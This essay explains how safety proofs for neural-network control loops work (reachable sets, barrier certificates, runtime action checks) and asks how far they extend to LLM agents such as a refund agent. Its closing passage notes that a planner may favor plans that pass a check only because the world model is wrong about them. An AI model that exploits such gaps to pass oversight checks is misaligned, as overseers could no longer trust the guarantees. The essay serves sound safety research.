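# What Closed-Loop Control Verification Teaches About Verifying General AI Agents

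## How a safety proof for a control loop works

Closed-loop verification is a branch of control engineering and computer science in which researchers try to prove mathematically that an automatic controller and the machine it controls never reach a dangerous state. They have applied it to trains, aircraft, cars and surgical robots. In the last decade, much of the work has turned to controllers that are neural networks. These are functions with thousands of numerical parameters set by training on data, and nobody can tell from the parameters how the controller will behave.

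Some researchers want to hold LLM agents to the same standard of proof. An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (a neural network that produces text) chooses a sequence of actions, such as tool calls, purchases or commands. Whether the proofs carry over to these agents depends on what such a proof requires, and the example of a car with a brake shows all the requirements.

### A car, an obstacle and 40 metres

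A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) along a straight road towards a fixed obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second, so its maximum braking rate is b = 5 m/s².

Engineers call the thing under control the plant; here it is the car with its road and its obstacle. The state is the list of numbers that settles what can happen next. Two numbers suffice for this car: the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. A sensor measures them, and a controller turns the measurement into an action, a braking rate a somewhere between 0 and 5. The plant model describes how the state changes under that action:

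d′ = −v and v′ = −a, until v reaches 0, after which the car stands still.

(The prime means "rate of change per second".) The controller and plant together form a closed loop because each action changes what the controller receives next. Braking lowers the speed, the sensor measures the lower speed, and the next braking command depends on that measurement. The last thing we need is a specification, which formally defines the acceptable states or sequences of events. Here it requires d > 0 at every moment, so the failure region is the set of all states with d ≤ 0.

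Suppose the controller brakes fully from now on. After t seconds the speed is v − bt and the car has covered vt − bt²/2 metres. The speed reaches zero at t = v/b, which is 4 seconds for the numbers above. Substituting t = v/b gives a stopping distance of v²/(2b), or 400/10 = 40 m. So it is enough to brake fully as soon as the remaining distance falls to v²/(2b) plus one metre.

The calculation assumes that the car obeys the two equations, the brakes deliver 5 m/s² the instant the rule requires it, the obstacle stays put, and the sensor reports d and v correctly. Under these assumptions, it proves that the car stops short of the obstacle from any starting state where d is at least v²/(2b) + 1. That covers infinitely many starting states, which no number of test drives could. It does not cover a wet road, a late brake command or a distance reading that is two metres off, because each violates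 one of the assumptions.

### A neural network in place of the rule

A small neural network can replace the rule, taking d and v as inputs and producing the braking rate a. Unlike the rule, the network can't be checked just by reading it. The obvious alternative is to simulate many approaches to the obstacle and count the crashes.

Because d and v vary continuously, any finite number of runs leaves almost every starting state untried. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes a network trained to drive behind another car in a highway simulator. An improved version completed 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash. A tool that examines all inputs then found 11,059 regions of inputs in which the network's action violated the safety condition. Simulations from representative points in those regions produced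 4,852 crashes in the simulator's ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a hard-braking car.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and one early prototype used 45 small neural networks in place of a very large table of turn advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulated encounters. A batch averaged 17.07 near-collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude but 0.07 when their altitudes were converging, so at least 93 of the converging-altitude batches contained none. An exhaustive search usually found a near-collision within a minute. It eventually found one with converging altitudes in which the aircraft using the system flew at 964 feet per second, whereas that aircraft never exceeded 343 in the simulated near-collisions of that kind. The simulations and the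 search both assumed favorable conditions: perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advisories, and an intruder that flies straight.

Another shortcut is to prove something about the network alone. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) points out that much of the formal work on neural networks does this, typically for image classifiers. For the car, a verifier might prove that the network outputs full braking at every speed whenever the obstacle is 30 m away or less. A network with this property can still cause a crash. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 m to stop, so if the network first brakes at 30 m, the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The stopping distance comes from the plant model and cannot be derived from the network's parameters.

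The same gap exists in the ACAS Xu work. A standard property for those networks requires a turn command whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran explain that satisfying this property proves little because safety also depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and on later advisories, which may reverse it. In one near-collision they found, a tail chase, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's line of flight when the networks commanded a turn that took it back into the intruder's path.

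### Pushing a set of states through the loop

One way to prove something about the whole loop is to follow all the starting states at once. The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can enter within a given time from given starting states. If this set doesn't overlap the failure region, the loop is safe for that time. *ReachNN* (2019) notes that computing the exact set is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it for every system of this kind. Tools therefore compute a sound over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones.

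For the car the procedure might go like this. The numbers are for illustration, and the network updates its braking rate every half second.

1. Enclose the starting states. The car is between 60 and 61 m from the obstacle and its speed is between 19.5 and 20 m/s. In the plane of d and v this is a small box.
2. Bound the network's outputs over the whole box. Suppose a tool establishes that for every state in the box the braking rate lies between 4 and 5 m/s².
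3. Push the box through the plant model, using the extremes. Half a second later the speed lies between 17 and 18 m/s and the distance between 50.5 and 51.875 m.
4. Check the new box against the failure region. It is nowhere near d ≤ 0, and since the distance only ever shrinks, the check at the end of the half second covers the moments before it too.
5. Repeat from the new box, until the car has stopped.

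If the lower bound of 4 m/s² also holds in all the later boxes, the worst car needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m to stop, so every car stops at least 10 m short, which completes the proof. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) describes the same method in general form, alternating between bounding the network's output and computing the plant's reachable set.

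In step 2, once the bound is known, the calculation treats the network as though it might produce any output within the bound from any state in the box, as in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019). The rest of the step then doesn't depend on the network's inner workings, which makes the method workable but introduces some imprecision. For example, the second box includes a corner where the distance is 50.5 m and the speed is 17 m/s, which no car can reach. Only a car that started fastest and braked most weakly can have come as close as 50.5 m, and that car is still moving at 18 m/s. The next step nevertheless starts from the whole box, including this corner.

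The extra states cause no problem in this example, but in general they accumulate, and after enough steps the computed set can grow until it overlaps the failure region whatever the controller does. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, says tools of this type stop at a finite time horizon because these errors compound. The braking car is an easy case because it stops within five seconds, whereas a drug pump keeps running.

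Tighter bounds take longer to compute. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) describes the fast methods as too loose to verify useful properties and the tight ones as too slow to use while the machine is running. Its compromise is to use a fast method and put part of the time saved into splitting the starting box into smaller boxes and treating each separately. This tightens the bounds because smaller boxes include fewer states that the machine can't reach.

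The computation can also run backwards. Bak and Tran start from the near-collisions and work out which states could have led to them one second earlier, then one second before that, until either no predecessors remain or the chain reaches an allowed starting state. They also round the state to a grid before it enters the networks, so each network has finitely many possible inputs in the region of interest, and the analysis can run it on all of them. When they limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, no chain reached a starting state, which proved the rounded system safe in that speed range.

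### A line that the loop cannot cross

The other main method does away with the step-by-step bookkeeping. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state x and satisfies three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every state in the failure region.
3. The closed loop never carries B from zero or below to above zero.

For a system that moves in discrete steps, *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) writes the last condition as B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ λB(x) for every state x outside the failure region. Here π is the controller, f is the plant model, and λ can be any fixed positive number. Since f(x, π(x)) is the state one step later, the condition applies to the loop formed by the controller and the plant.

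The three conditions cover unlimited time because none of them depends on time. A run starts with B at or below zero, and B is still at or below zero one step later. The same argument applies to every later step, so B never becomes positive. The run therefore never enters the failure region, where B is positive. *A Physics-Informed Scenario Approach with Data Mitigation for Safety Verification* (2024) credits the theorem to Prajna and Jadbabaie, who published it in 2004, and states its conclusion for an infinite time horizon.

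The braking calculation already contains such a function. Take

B(d, v) = v²/(2b) + 1 − d,

the stopping distance plus one metre, minus the distance available. It is at or below zero exactly in the starting states that the hand-written rule could handle. In the failure region, where d ≤ 0, it is at least 1. To check the remaining condition, work out how fast B changes while the car moves. The two equations of the plant model give B′ = v(1 − a/b). Under full braking a equals b and B stays constant; under anything weaker it rises. So it is enough that the network commands full braking whenever B lies between −1 and 0, in other words whenever the car has between one and two metres more than its stopping distance plus nothing else to spare. Farther out, the network may do anything. (If it acts only every half second, the band has to be wider, to allow for the ground covered in between.)

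This last requirement concerns the network alone, and a network verifier can check it. The 30 m property also concerned the network alone and was worthless, but the new requirement is derived from a proof about the loop, so it incorporates the plant model.

Prebet and colleagues split their highway problem in the same way. Using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix computation with physical motion, they first proved that a condition keeps a car from hitting the one in front for a trip of any length. The condition requires at least a car's length between the points where the two cars would come to rest, each calculated with the formula v²/(2b). They then checked whether the network's action meets this condition in every state the proof covers, and the 11,059 regions are where it did not.

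*Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) shows that the states with B ≤ 0 are themselves an over-approximation of the reachable set, one that holds for all times at once. The hard part is finding B. A person can write it down for a system with two variables and textbook physics. For harder systems, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as B, while a checker searches for states that violate one of the certificate's conditions and returns them as new training examples. Only the final check has to be trustworthy, because any function that passes it is a valid certificate, however it was found.

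### What a failed proof means

A verification method is sound if it never classifies a system as safe when the model allows that system to fail. Over-approximating the reachable set makes the method sound because the enlarged set contains the true one, so if the enlarged set misses the failure region, the true set does too. But an overlap with the failure region doesn't prove that the system can fail, since the overlap may contain only states that the loop can't enter, such as those in the corner of an enclosing box.

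In the example of the car at 60 m, the network never brakes at less than 4 m/s², but a crude tool in step 2 might only prove a lower bound of 2 m/s². The calculation must then allow for a car that needs 20²/(2 × 2) = 100 m to stop. The proof fails because the computed set includes the obstacle's position, but the real car would always stop at least 10 m before the obstacle, so the result should be reported as "unknown".

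Failing to find a barrier certificate doesn't prove that a system is unsafe. According to *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023), certificates of the kind it uses exist for any safe system. But a search covers only one family of functions, such as polynomials up to a certain degree or neural networks of a certain size, and that family may not contain one.

Proving that a system is unsafe requires a concrete run that ends in failure. When Bak and Tran's safety proof fails, they take a starting state from the failed proof and replay it on the original system, without the rounding. If no near-collision occurs, they make the grid finer and try again. They prove that this procedure ends with either a safety proof for the rounded system or a near-collision in the original one. They warn that the original system may be unsafe even if the rounded one is safe,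 so anyone relying on the proof would have to fly with the rounding in place.

Simulations can also produce false alarms. Prebet and colleagues found 181 crashes in one traffic setting and 40 in another in which the car braked as hard as it could, although their proof rules out such crashes. They traced these to the simulator's coarse time steps. With a finer step, the spurious crashes disappeared, while almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

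### The same parts for an LLM agent

An LLM agent also runs in a closed loop. For example, when an agent that handles refunds for an online shop writes to a customer, the customer's answer becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next action. Each part of the braking-car proof has a counterpart in this loop.

| Part of the proof | Braking car | LLM agent handling refunds |
|---|---|---|
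| Controller | Small neural network | Language model with its instructions and the software around it |
| Plant | Car, road and obstacle | Order database, payment service, mailboxes, customers and staff |
| State | Distance and speed | Balances, files and permissions, but also what the people involved know and intend |
| Sensor | Measurement of distance and speed | Text: messages, documents, output from tools |
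| Action | Braking rate from 0 to 5 m/s² | A message, a database command, a payment |
| Plant model | Two equations | A world model, covering software and people |
| Starting states | Distance at least v²/(2b) + 1 | Every situation in which the shop might switch the agent on |
| Failure region | Distance zero or less | Harm, such as a payment to a fraudster or a leak of customer data |

Both controllers are neural networks, and bounding the outputs of a very large one is, at least initially, a problem of scale. Modelling the plant is harder. Both proof methods need a plant model, because a reachable-set tool pushes its boxes through it and a barrier certificate includes it in the third condition. Two lines of school physics were enough to produce the 40 m for the car, but nobody has a comparable f for a shop's customers. Even for robots, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the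 report of an international workshop on verification, lists modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the main challenges. The failure region is also different, since "distance zero or less" is a condition on one measured number, while no database has a field for harm to a customer.

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for attempting such proofs for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines it by three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world; a safety specification, which describes mathematically which of those effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The paper requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification,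 and to over-approximate them where feasible.

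## How large a system the proofs can cover

For neural-network controllers, proofs about the whole loop currently cover about a dozen state variables, a few hundred neurons and some seconds of operation. The most systematic record is a yearly competition in which developers run their verification tools on a shared set of control problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. Six of the problems show the range:

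| Problem | State variables | Time to cover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a braking car | 6 | 5 s | All four tools found a proof (one for a variant of the loop) |
| Cart on a spring, steadied by a swinging weight | 4 | 20 s | Three tools found a proof |
| Drone climbing to a set height | 12 | 5 s | Two tools found a proof |
| Airplane staying near its course | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a run that fails |
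| Pole balancing on a moving cart | 4 | 10 s | One tool found a proof, for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft approaching another | 4 | 40 s | One tool found a proof, for a smaller set of starting states |

The drone is the largest system for which any tool found a proof. Its 12 variables are its position, its velocity, three angles and the rates at which those angles change. A network with three layers of 64 neurons controls it ten times a second. A tool called CORA needed 33 seconds for the proof. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes, after cutting the set of starting states into 1,024 boxes. A third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only when the starting range of each position and velocity was a hundred times narrower.

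The 2025 competition used the same 12 problems and the same hardware, and the lists of proved, refuted and unsettled cases hardly changed. Only JuliaReach got much faster. Its time on a double pendulum, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14. A year without new proofs suggests that the remaining cases are hard, though the competition doesn't show the limit of what the field can do, because the participants agree on problems that several tools can attempt.

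The highway proof by Prebet and colleagues has no time limit. It covers two cars in one lane, each with a position, a speed and an acceleration, and it holds for any car length, speed limit, reaction time and braking force within the stated constraints. KeYmaera X checks the main argument for the rear car in about 15 seconds. But the proof is about a driving rule, and neither of the two networks trained for the task obeyed that rule everywhere. The first had 14,917 regions of inputs with violations, which took 3.6 hours to list. Because the effort of checking grows exponentially with network size, the researchers shrank the second network to two layers of 16 neurons. It also broke the rule, even though they had made its task easier by assuming that, among the cars further ahead, each was faster than the one behind it.

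### Networks without a plant

Tools that examine a network by itself can be applied to much larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 sets of problems with networks from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and the tools had to determine whether small changes to the pixels can change its label. A network's inclusion doesn't mean that a tool settled the questions about it. A proof that a label is stable also involves no plant, so it has the same gap as the 30 m property of the braking car.

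One set of problems consists of two image classifiers built as transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and only two or three layers, because their proposers kept them small so that the tools might be able to verify them. The tools must determine whether a small photograph keeps its label when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255. Another set does include a plant, a network with 275 parameters that imitates a drone flying in two dimensions.

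### Why the effort grows so fast

Suppose a tool divides the range of every state variable into 100 intervals and checks every combination. The braking car has two variables and therefore 100², or 10⁴, combinations. Six variables give 10¹², and the drone's twelve give 10²⁴. At a million combinations a second, checking the car takes a hundredth of a second, the six-variable system 12 days, and the drone about 32 billion years.

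Reachability tools avoid the full grid by following only the states that the loop can enter from the starting set. But when the computed sets are too loose and the tool has to split the starting set, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of ranges split, as it does with a grid. Halving six starting ranges gives 64 boxes, and halving them again gives 4,096. For the drone, JuliaReach could handle a box a hundred times narrower than the original starting set in six directions. Covering the original set would take 10¹² such boxes, or about 300,000 years of computing at ten seconds a box.

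Time adds a different problem, because overestimates compound from step to step. If the plant rotates a square with sides of length 1 by 45 degrees, the square's diagonal, which is √2 long, becomes horizontal, so an upright box enclosing the result needs sides of length √2. The next step starts from the whole box and enlarges it by the same factor. After ten steps the sides are (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as long, although the true set is still its original size.

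The cart on a spring behaves almost exactly like this. As it swings, its position and speed trace out a circle, making about 25 eighth-turns in the problem's 20 seconds. A tool that drew a new upright box after each eighth-turn would widen the starting range from 0.1 to about 580, but the specification allows only 4. CORA still proves this case, in nine seconds, because it uses shapes that can turn and bend with the true set.

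Better shapes remove the loss from pure rotation, but every pass through the neural network still adds some error. The network that balances the pole acts 50 times a second, or 500 passes in ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail because of this frequency. CORA found a proof only after shrinking each starting range to 40 percent of its original size. On the spacecraft problem, CORA's simulated runs looked stable while its computed set "explodes over time". The specification adds to the difficulty there because it is a speed limit that depends on the distance between the two craft.

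### Model-checking a language model

If a controller can receive only a limited number of inputs, a tool can run it on all of them without analyzing its inner workings. Bak and Tran made this possible for collision-avoidance networks by rounding the inputs. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does it with language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest of these is about 20,000 times the size of the two deliberately small transformers in VNN-COMP.

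The models play small games with complete rules. A game has a finite list of states and, for every state and action, the probability of each next state. In one of them, Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a 4 × 4 grid of ice from one corner to the opposite one without stepping into a hole. It moves in the direction it chose a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The tool works like this:

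1. It turns the current state into a prompt that contains the rules, the agent's position and a request to answer with one action.
2. It runs the language model and converts the answer into an action. If the answer is unreadable, a default action can take its place.
3. It looks up which states can follow from that action and adds any new ones to its list.
4. It repeats this until the list contains no unexplored states. Then Storm, a program for checking probabilistic systems, computes the exact probability that the agent ever enters a bad state.

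The tool visits only the states that the model's own choices lead to. This kept the number of explored states small, between 4 and 691.

In Frozen Lake, four of the five models end up in the water with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a small network trained on the game. The fifth has a probability of zero, but this guarantee is vacuous because the model only ever reaches four cells. Any path to the goal passes through at least seven, so it never gets there. In a simple stock-trading game, a model with 3 billion parameters reaches 691 states and goes bankrupt with a probability of 0.15.

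Running the model takes most of the time. A small model that reasons at length before it answers needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, and it hit the five-hour limit on the trading game. Stronger models would presumably play better than these, which had to fit on one ordinary computer, but they would still need at least one run per state.

One run per state is enough only because these agents are memoryless. Their prompt contains the current state and nothing about earlier moves. An ordinary LLM agent's prompt also includes its earlier messages and tool outputs, any of which can change what it does next, so each history counts as a separate input. With three possible outcomes per move, 20 moves can produce 3²⁰ histories, about 3.5 billion, on the same 17 states. Gross and colleagues also fixed the random seeds so that a model always gave the same answer to the same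 prompt. If the answers vary, as they usually do in practice, the tool would need the probability of every answer, which the software that ran the models doesn't provide.

### From writing code to issuing commands

How much a proof can cover also depends on the language model's job. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey the use of language models in networked machines, vehicles and groups of robots. They sort the work by whether the model helps at design time, supervises a conventional controller, or dominates the control loop. They observe that formal assurance often weakens as the models become more capable.

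A language model might write the control code for an industrial machine at design time. The code is fixed before the machine starts, and engineers can check it with the same tools they use for code written by people. Because the model takes no part in the running loop, its size and behavior are irrelevant to the proof.

A supervising model changes a fast controller's settings, such as its target speed, every few seconds or minutes. Du and Chan write the setting as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal value and δ is the model's error. If the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the setting, the error changes the output by at most L·|δ|. With L = 0.5, a target speed that is wrong by 4 m/s changes the acceleration by at most 2 m/s². If the fast control loop can tolerate disturbances of that size, the machine stays close to where it should be.

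The weak point is the bound on δ. Du and Chan call their result "a design template, not a theorem". They assume only that errors larger than a given size are unlikely, and they allow that very large errors may not be rare. Someone still has to establish the probabilities for the model in question.

If engineers restrict the setting to values that are all safe, the proof needs no assumption about the language model that chooses among them. For instance, the model could choose how many metres of margin the braking car keeps, from 1 to 20. The braking rule avoids the obstacle with any margin in that range, so a poor choice can only make the car stop too early.

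When the model issues the commands itself, no proven inner controller absorbs its errors. Du and Chan write that language models have no stability properties of their own and are too slow for the innermost loops, and they call the lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem. The online shop's refund agent belongs in this class because it sends payments and messages directly. It isn't clear what δ would be for such an agent, because a target speed can be wrong by 4 m/s, but nobody has a scale for how wrong a message to a customer is.

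### What undecidability excludes

Some critics think that verifying advanced AI is impossible in principle. They can point to Rice's theorem, according to which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have it or none do). Alfonseca and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P and then does harm. The second program is harmful exactly if P finishes, so a checker that could always tell harmful programs from harmless ones could also tell which programs finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

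The argument is correct, but it only rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. Verification tools work on particular systems and may return "unknown". They found a proof for the drone even though computing the exact reachable set is also undecidable.

Engineers can also build the system so that a proof is easy to find. The ARCH-COMP problems include a robot that must drive around an obstacle, with two controllers of the same size. The developers trained one in the usual way, on individual states, and the other on sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the first controller, and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

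The theorem does partly limit what can be verified about an LLM agent that writes and runs its own programs. A checker that must never let a harmful program through has to reject every program it can't classify, and some of those will be harmless. For a neural network of fixed size, the obstacle is computing time, because checking such networks is NP-complete and the known methods can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

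### Checking the action instead of the network

The proof doesn't have to cover the network, however large it is, if a separate program checks each action the network proposes before the machine carries it out. In the braking-car example, the car is 52 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, and the network, which acts every half second, proposes not to brake. Half a second later the car would be 42 m away. It needs 40 m to stop plus one metre of margin, so the program allows the action. If the car started at 50 m, the same action would leave only 40 m, so the program would reject it and the car would brake. The check is the same line of arithmetic whether the network has 32 neurons or a trillion parameters.

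Prebet and colleagues derived such a check from their proof of the driving rule. Their first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs behind a hard-braking car. With the check, it never crashed, whether the car replaced a rejected action with braking or with the safe action that the network ranked highest. A program could similarly check an LLM agent's tool calls or whole plans before they take effect.

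The proof then depends on the plant model (for an LLM agent, the world model), because the check uses it to predict what the action will do. The highway study shows how this can go wrong. The check approves "brake" in every state that the proof covers. But in the simulator's default configuration, "brake" only lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and accelerate. The check would have approved this, so the researchers trained new networks with direct control of the brakes.

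One of their safeguards normally relies on the check only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. The simulator departed from the model so often that this condition would have switched the safeguard off in most states, so they relaxed the condition. The safeguard now tests only whether the current state lies in the region that the proof covers.

Predictions are harder still when a person is part of the plant. In one of the ARCH-COMP problems, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. The tools simplified this by assuming a single type of response. For the same network, aircraft and initial climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved safety if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and both found a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the worst.

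For the refund agent, a program can compare a proposed payment with the order amount, and the account number with the customer's record, because these are fields in a database. The database has no field for whether the customer is lying or what a staff member will do after reading the agent's message. A world model that allows people to do anything would make the check reject almost every message, but if the model rules out some behavior, somebody has to justify ruling it out.

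## The plant model, and what replaces it outside control

The model of the braking car also excludes some behaviors, such as speeding up under braking or stopping instantly from 20 m/s. Nobody asks the engineer to defend these exclusions, because physics provides most of the justification and measurement provides the rest.

### Where the car's equations get their authority

The equation d′ = −v follows from the definition of speed. The equation v′ = −a is Newton's second law, where a is the braking force divided by the car's mass. The only unknown is the maximum braking rate b, which engineers can measure by braking fully on a test track. The equations also cover speeds and distances that nobody tested, so a few dozen measurements can support a proof about infinitely many starting states.

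Engineers treat the slope, the wind, the load and the wear of the tyres as a bounded disturbance, which may vary in any way within stated limits, rather than trying to predict them. A road that falls by 5 m in every 100 pulls the car forward at about 0.5 m/s², so brakes that slow the car at 5 m/s² on the flat slow it at about 4.5 m/s² there. Suppose tests on dry and wet roads, with different loads and slopes, give a braking deceleration b between 4 and 6 m/s².

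The proof now has to work for every value in that range. From 20 m/s the car needs 33 m to stop if b is 6, 40 m if it is 5, and 50 m if it is 4. The controller doesn't know which value applies today, so the safe distance rises from 40 to 50 m. In the barrier certificate only one number changes:

B(d, v) = v²/(2 × 4) + 1 − d.

This caution makes a car with good brakes stop farther from the obstacle than necessary. The car starts braking at 51 m, which includes a one-metre margin, and if it decelerates at 6 m/s², it stops almost 18 m short of the obstacle.

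A wider range is easier to defend, but the resulting guarantee is worth less:

| Weakest braking in the model | Distance needed from 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 40 m |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m |
| 1 m/s² (roughly, ice) | 200 m |
| 0.1 m/s² | 2,000 m |
| 0 | No distance is enough |

The model in the last row includes a car with no brakes, so the only car one can prove safe is a parked one. This guarantee is vacuous, meaning that it is true but useless for driving. An engineer who assumes braking of exactly 5 m/s² gets a more useful guarantee, but it is false on a wet hill, where the car brakes less strongly.

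Engineers can avoid this problem with cars because real brakes vary fairly little and because they can restrict the operating domain, the conditions under which the guarantee is meant to hold. If they exclude icy roads, 4 m/s² can stay as the lower limit, but someone then has to keep the car off icy roads.

The model also leaves out nearly everything about the car, from its colour to the temperature of its engine. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise allows an AI system's world model to leave out properties that don't matter for the model's purpose. For a safety proof, whatever the model omits must also be unable to push the real state outside the range that the model allows.

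### Six levels of world model

In AI research, "world model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* mentions models that predict how a system changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it. Most of the examples here are illustrations.

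| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data | A chatbot that its developers release after trying many prompts |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | A neural network that generates what a car's camera would film after each steering command |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people have made | A system that proposes many explanations for an outbreak, including the standard epidemic models |
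| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | An epidemic simulator that a language model wrote and epidemiologists checked line by line |
| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical laws | The car's distance and speed, with a proof that they account for every motion of its atoms |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world | A payment program that never issues more than $100, whatever messages it receives |

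"Sound abstraction" at level 4 means that the simplified system can do whatever the real system does next. It may also do more, as with any over-approximation. Level 5 has no world model because the proof needs no assumptions about the surroundings, whereas at level 0 the assumptions exist but nobody has written them down. The $100 limit also shows how little can be proved at level 5. It covers the amount of a payment but not whether the recipient is a fraudster, because that is a fact about the world.

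Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers build by hand at level 4 or 5, citing controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, where the surroundings are known or controllable. This seems too high, because the range from 4 to 6 m/s² comes from brake tests and an engineer's judgment, not from the physics of rubber and asphalt. Level 3 would fit better, and control engineers have evidently managed without level 4.

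The paper accepts that hand-built models may never be accurate enough for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, so machines would have to learn or write the models. A language model could write the world model as a program that people can read, which would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how thoroughly they audit it. Another approach is to assign each candidate theory a probability based on the data, which researchers approximate because the exact calculation is usually infeasible. The paper warns that many machine-learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations, which is the worst kind of error for a safety proof because it amounts to ruling out something that can happen.

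Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes prediction from assurance. A learned model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety argument has to establish what happens to this vehicle when visibility gets worse, and at what point the claim of safety no longer applies. According to Zou, such limits and assumptions are often not part of the learned model. For the braking car, a good predictor might put the braking rate at 5 m/s² and be right on most days, but the proof needs the worst-case rate of 4 m/s².

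### People as a set of possible behaviors

A world model will often have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both highly accurate and readable, and they note that such a model would amount to a general AI. They instead propose a nondeterministic world model, which lists a set of possible behaviors for each person. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe under all of them.

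The method works well if the set has a natural limit. Suppose the obstacle in front of the car is a pedestrian who may walk towards it at up to 2 m/s. We can't predict what she will do, but braking takes four seconds, and in that time she covers at most 8 m. So 48 m is enough when b is 5. If she may run at up to 10 m/s, the car needs 80 m. The specification has to change slightly, because a pedestrian can always walk into a parked car, so d > 0 now has to hold only while the car is moving. The nondeterministic model needs only a top speed, which is limited by human anatomy, while a probabilistic model would have to estimate how often pedestrians run at cars.

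For the refund agent, the behaviors that the model can include depend on the rule to be proved. If the rule is that the refunds for an order never exceed its price, the model can include every text a customer might write, honest or not. The rule still holds if the payment software adds up the refunds and blocks any that would exceed the price. A second rule might be that no customer comes to harm by acting on the agent's messages, setting aside how to define harm. A model that includes every possible reaction includes a customer who learns that a parcel is coming on Tuesday and waits for it in the middle of the road. No message is safe under this model, just as no distance is safe for the car without brakes. The modeller would have to exclude such reactions, but there is no equivalent of a test track for establishing what people never do.

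### What a wrong model costs

A proof can still be worth something if its model is wrong now and then. Suppose it covers n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the real system meets the specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, at the first two steps with probability at least (1 − ε)², and at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If it is right at all n steps, the proof applies.

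With ε = 0.001, the bound is 90 percent for 100 steps, 37 percent for 1,000 and less than 0.01 percent for 10,000. A car that acts every half second takes 1,000 steps in just over eight minutes. The proof gives no assurance against a crash in the remaining 63 percent of cases. The probability of a crash may be lower than that, because some model errors are harmless, such as assuming the brakes are weaker than they are.

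Getting 99 percent over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. Confirming that by observation, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 300,000 independent, error-free steps under the same conditions.

The bound also requires that the probability of an error is at most ε at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. An average error rate of ε isn't enough. Suppose a model goes wrong exactly once in every run of 1,000 steps, at a random moment. Its average error rate per step is 0.001, but the probability of an error-free run is zero, not the 37 percent that the bound would give. Errors in a model of people could well behave like this. For example, if a customer will eventually notice that the agent always gives in to a certain phrase, the error is still ahead no matter how long the model has been right.

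The value of ε must also hold for the situations the controller brings about. A system that searches for plans that pass a check may favor plans that pass only because the model is wrong about them, and an ε measured on ordinary behavior would then be too low.

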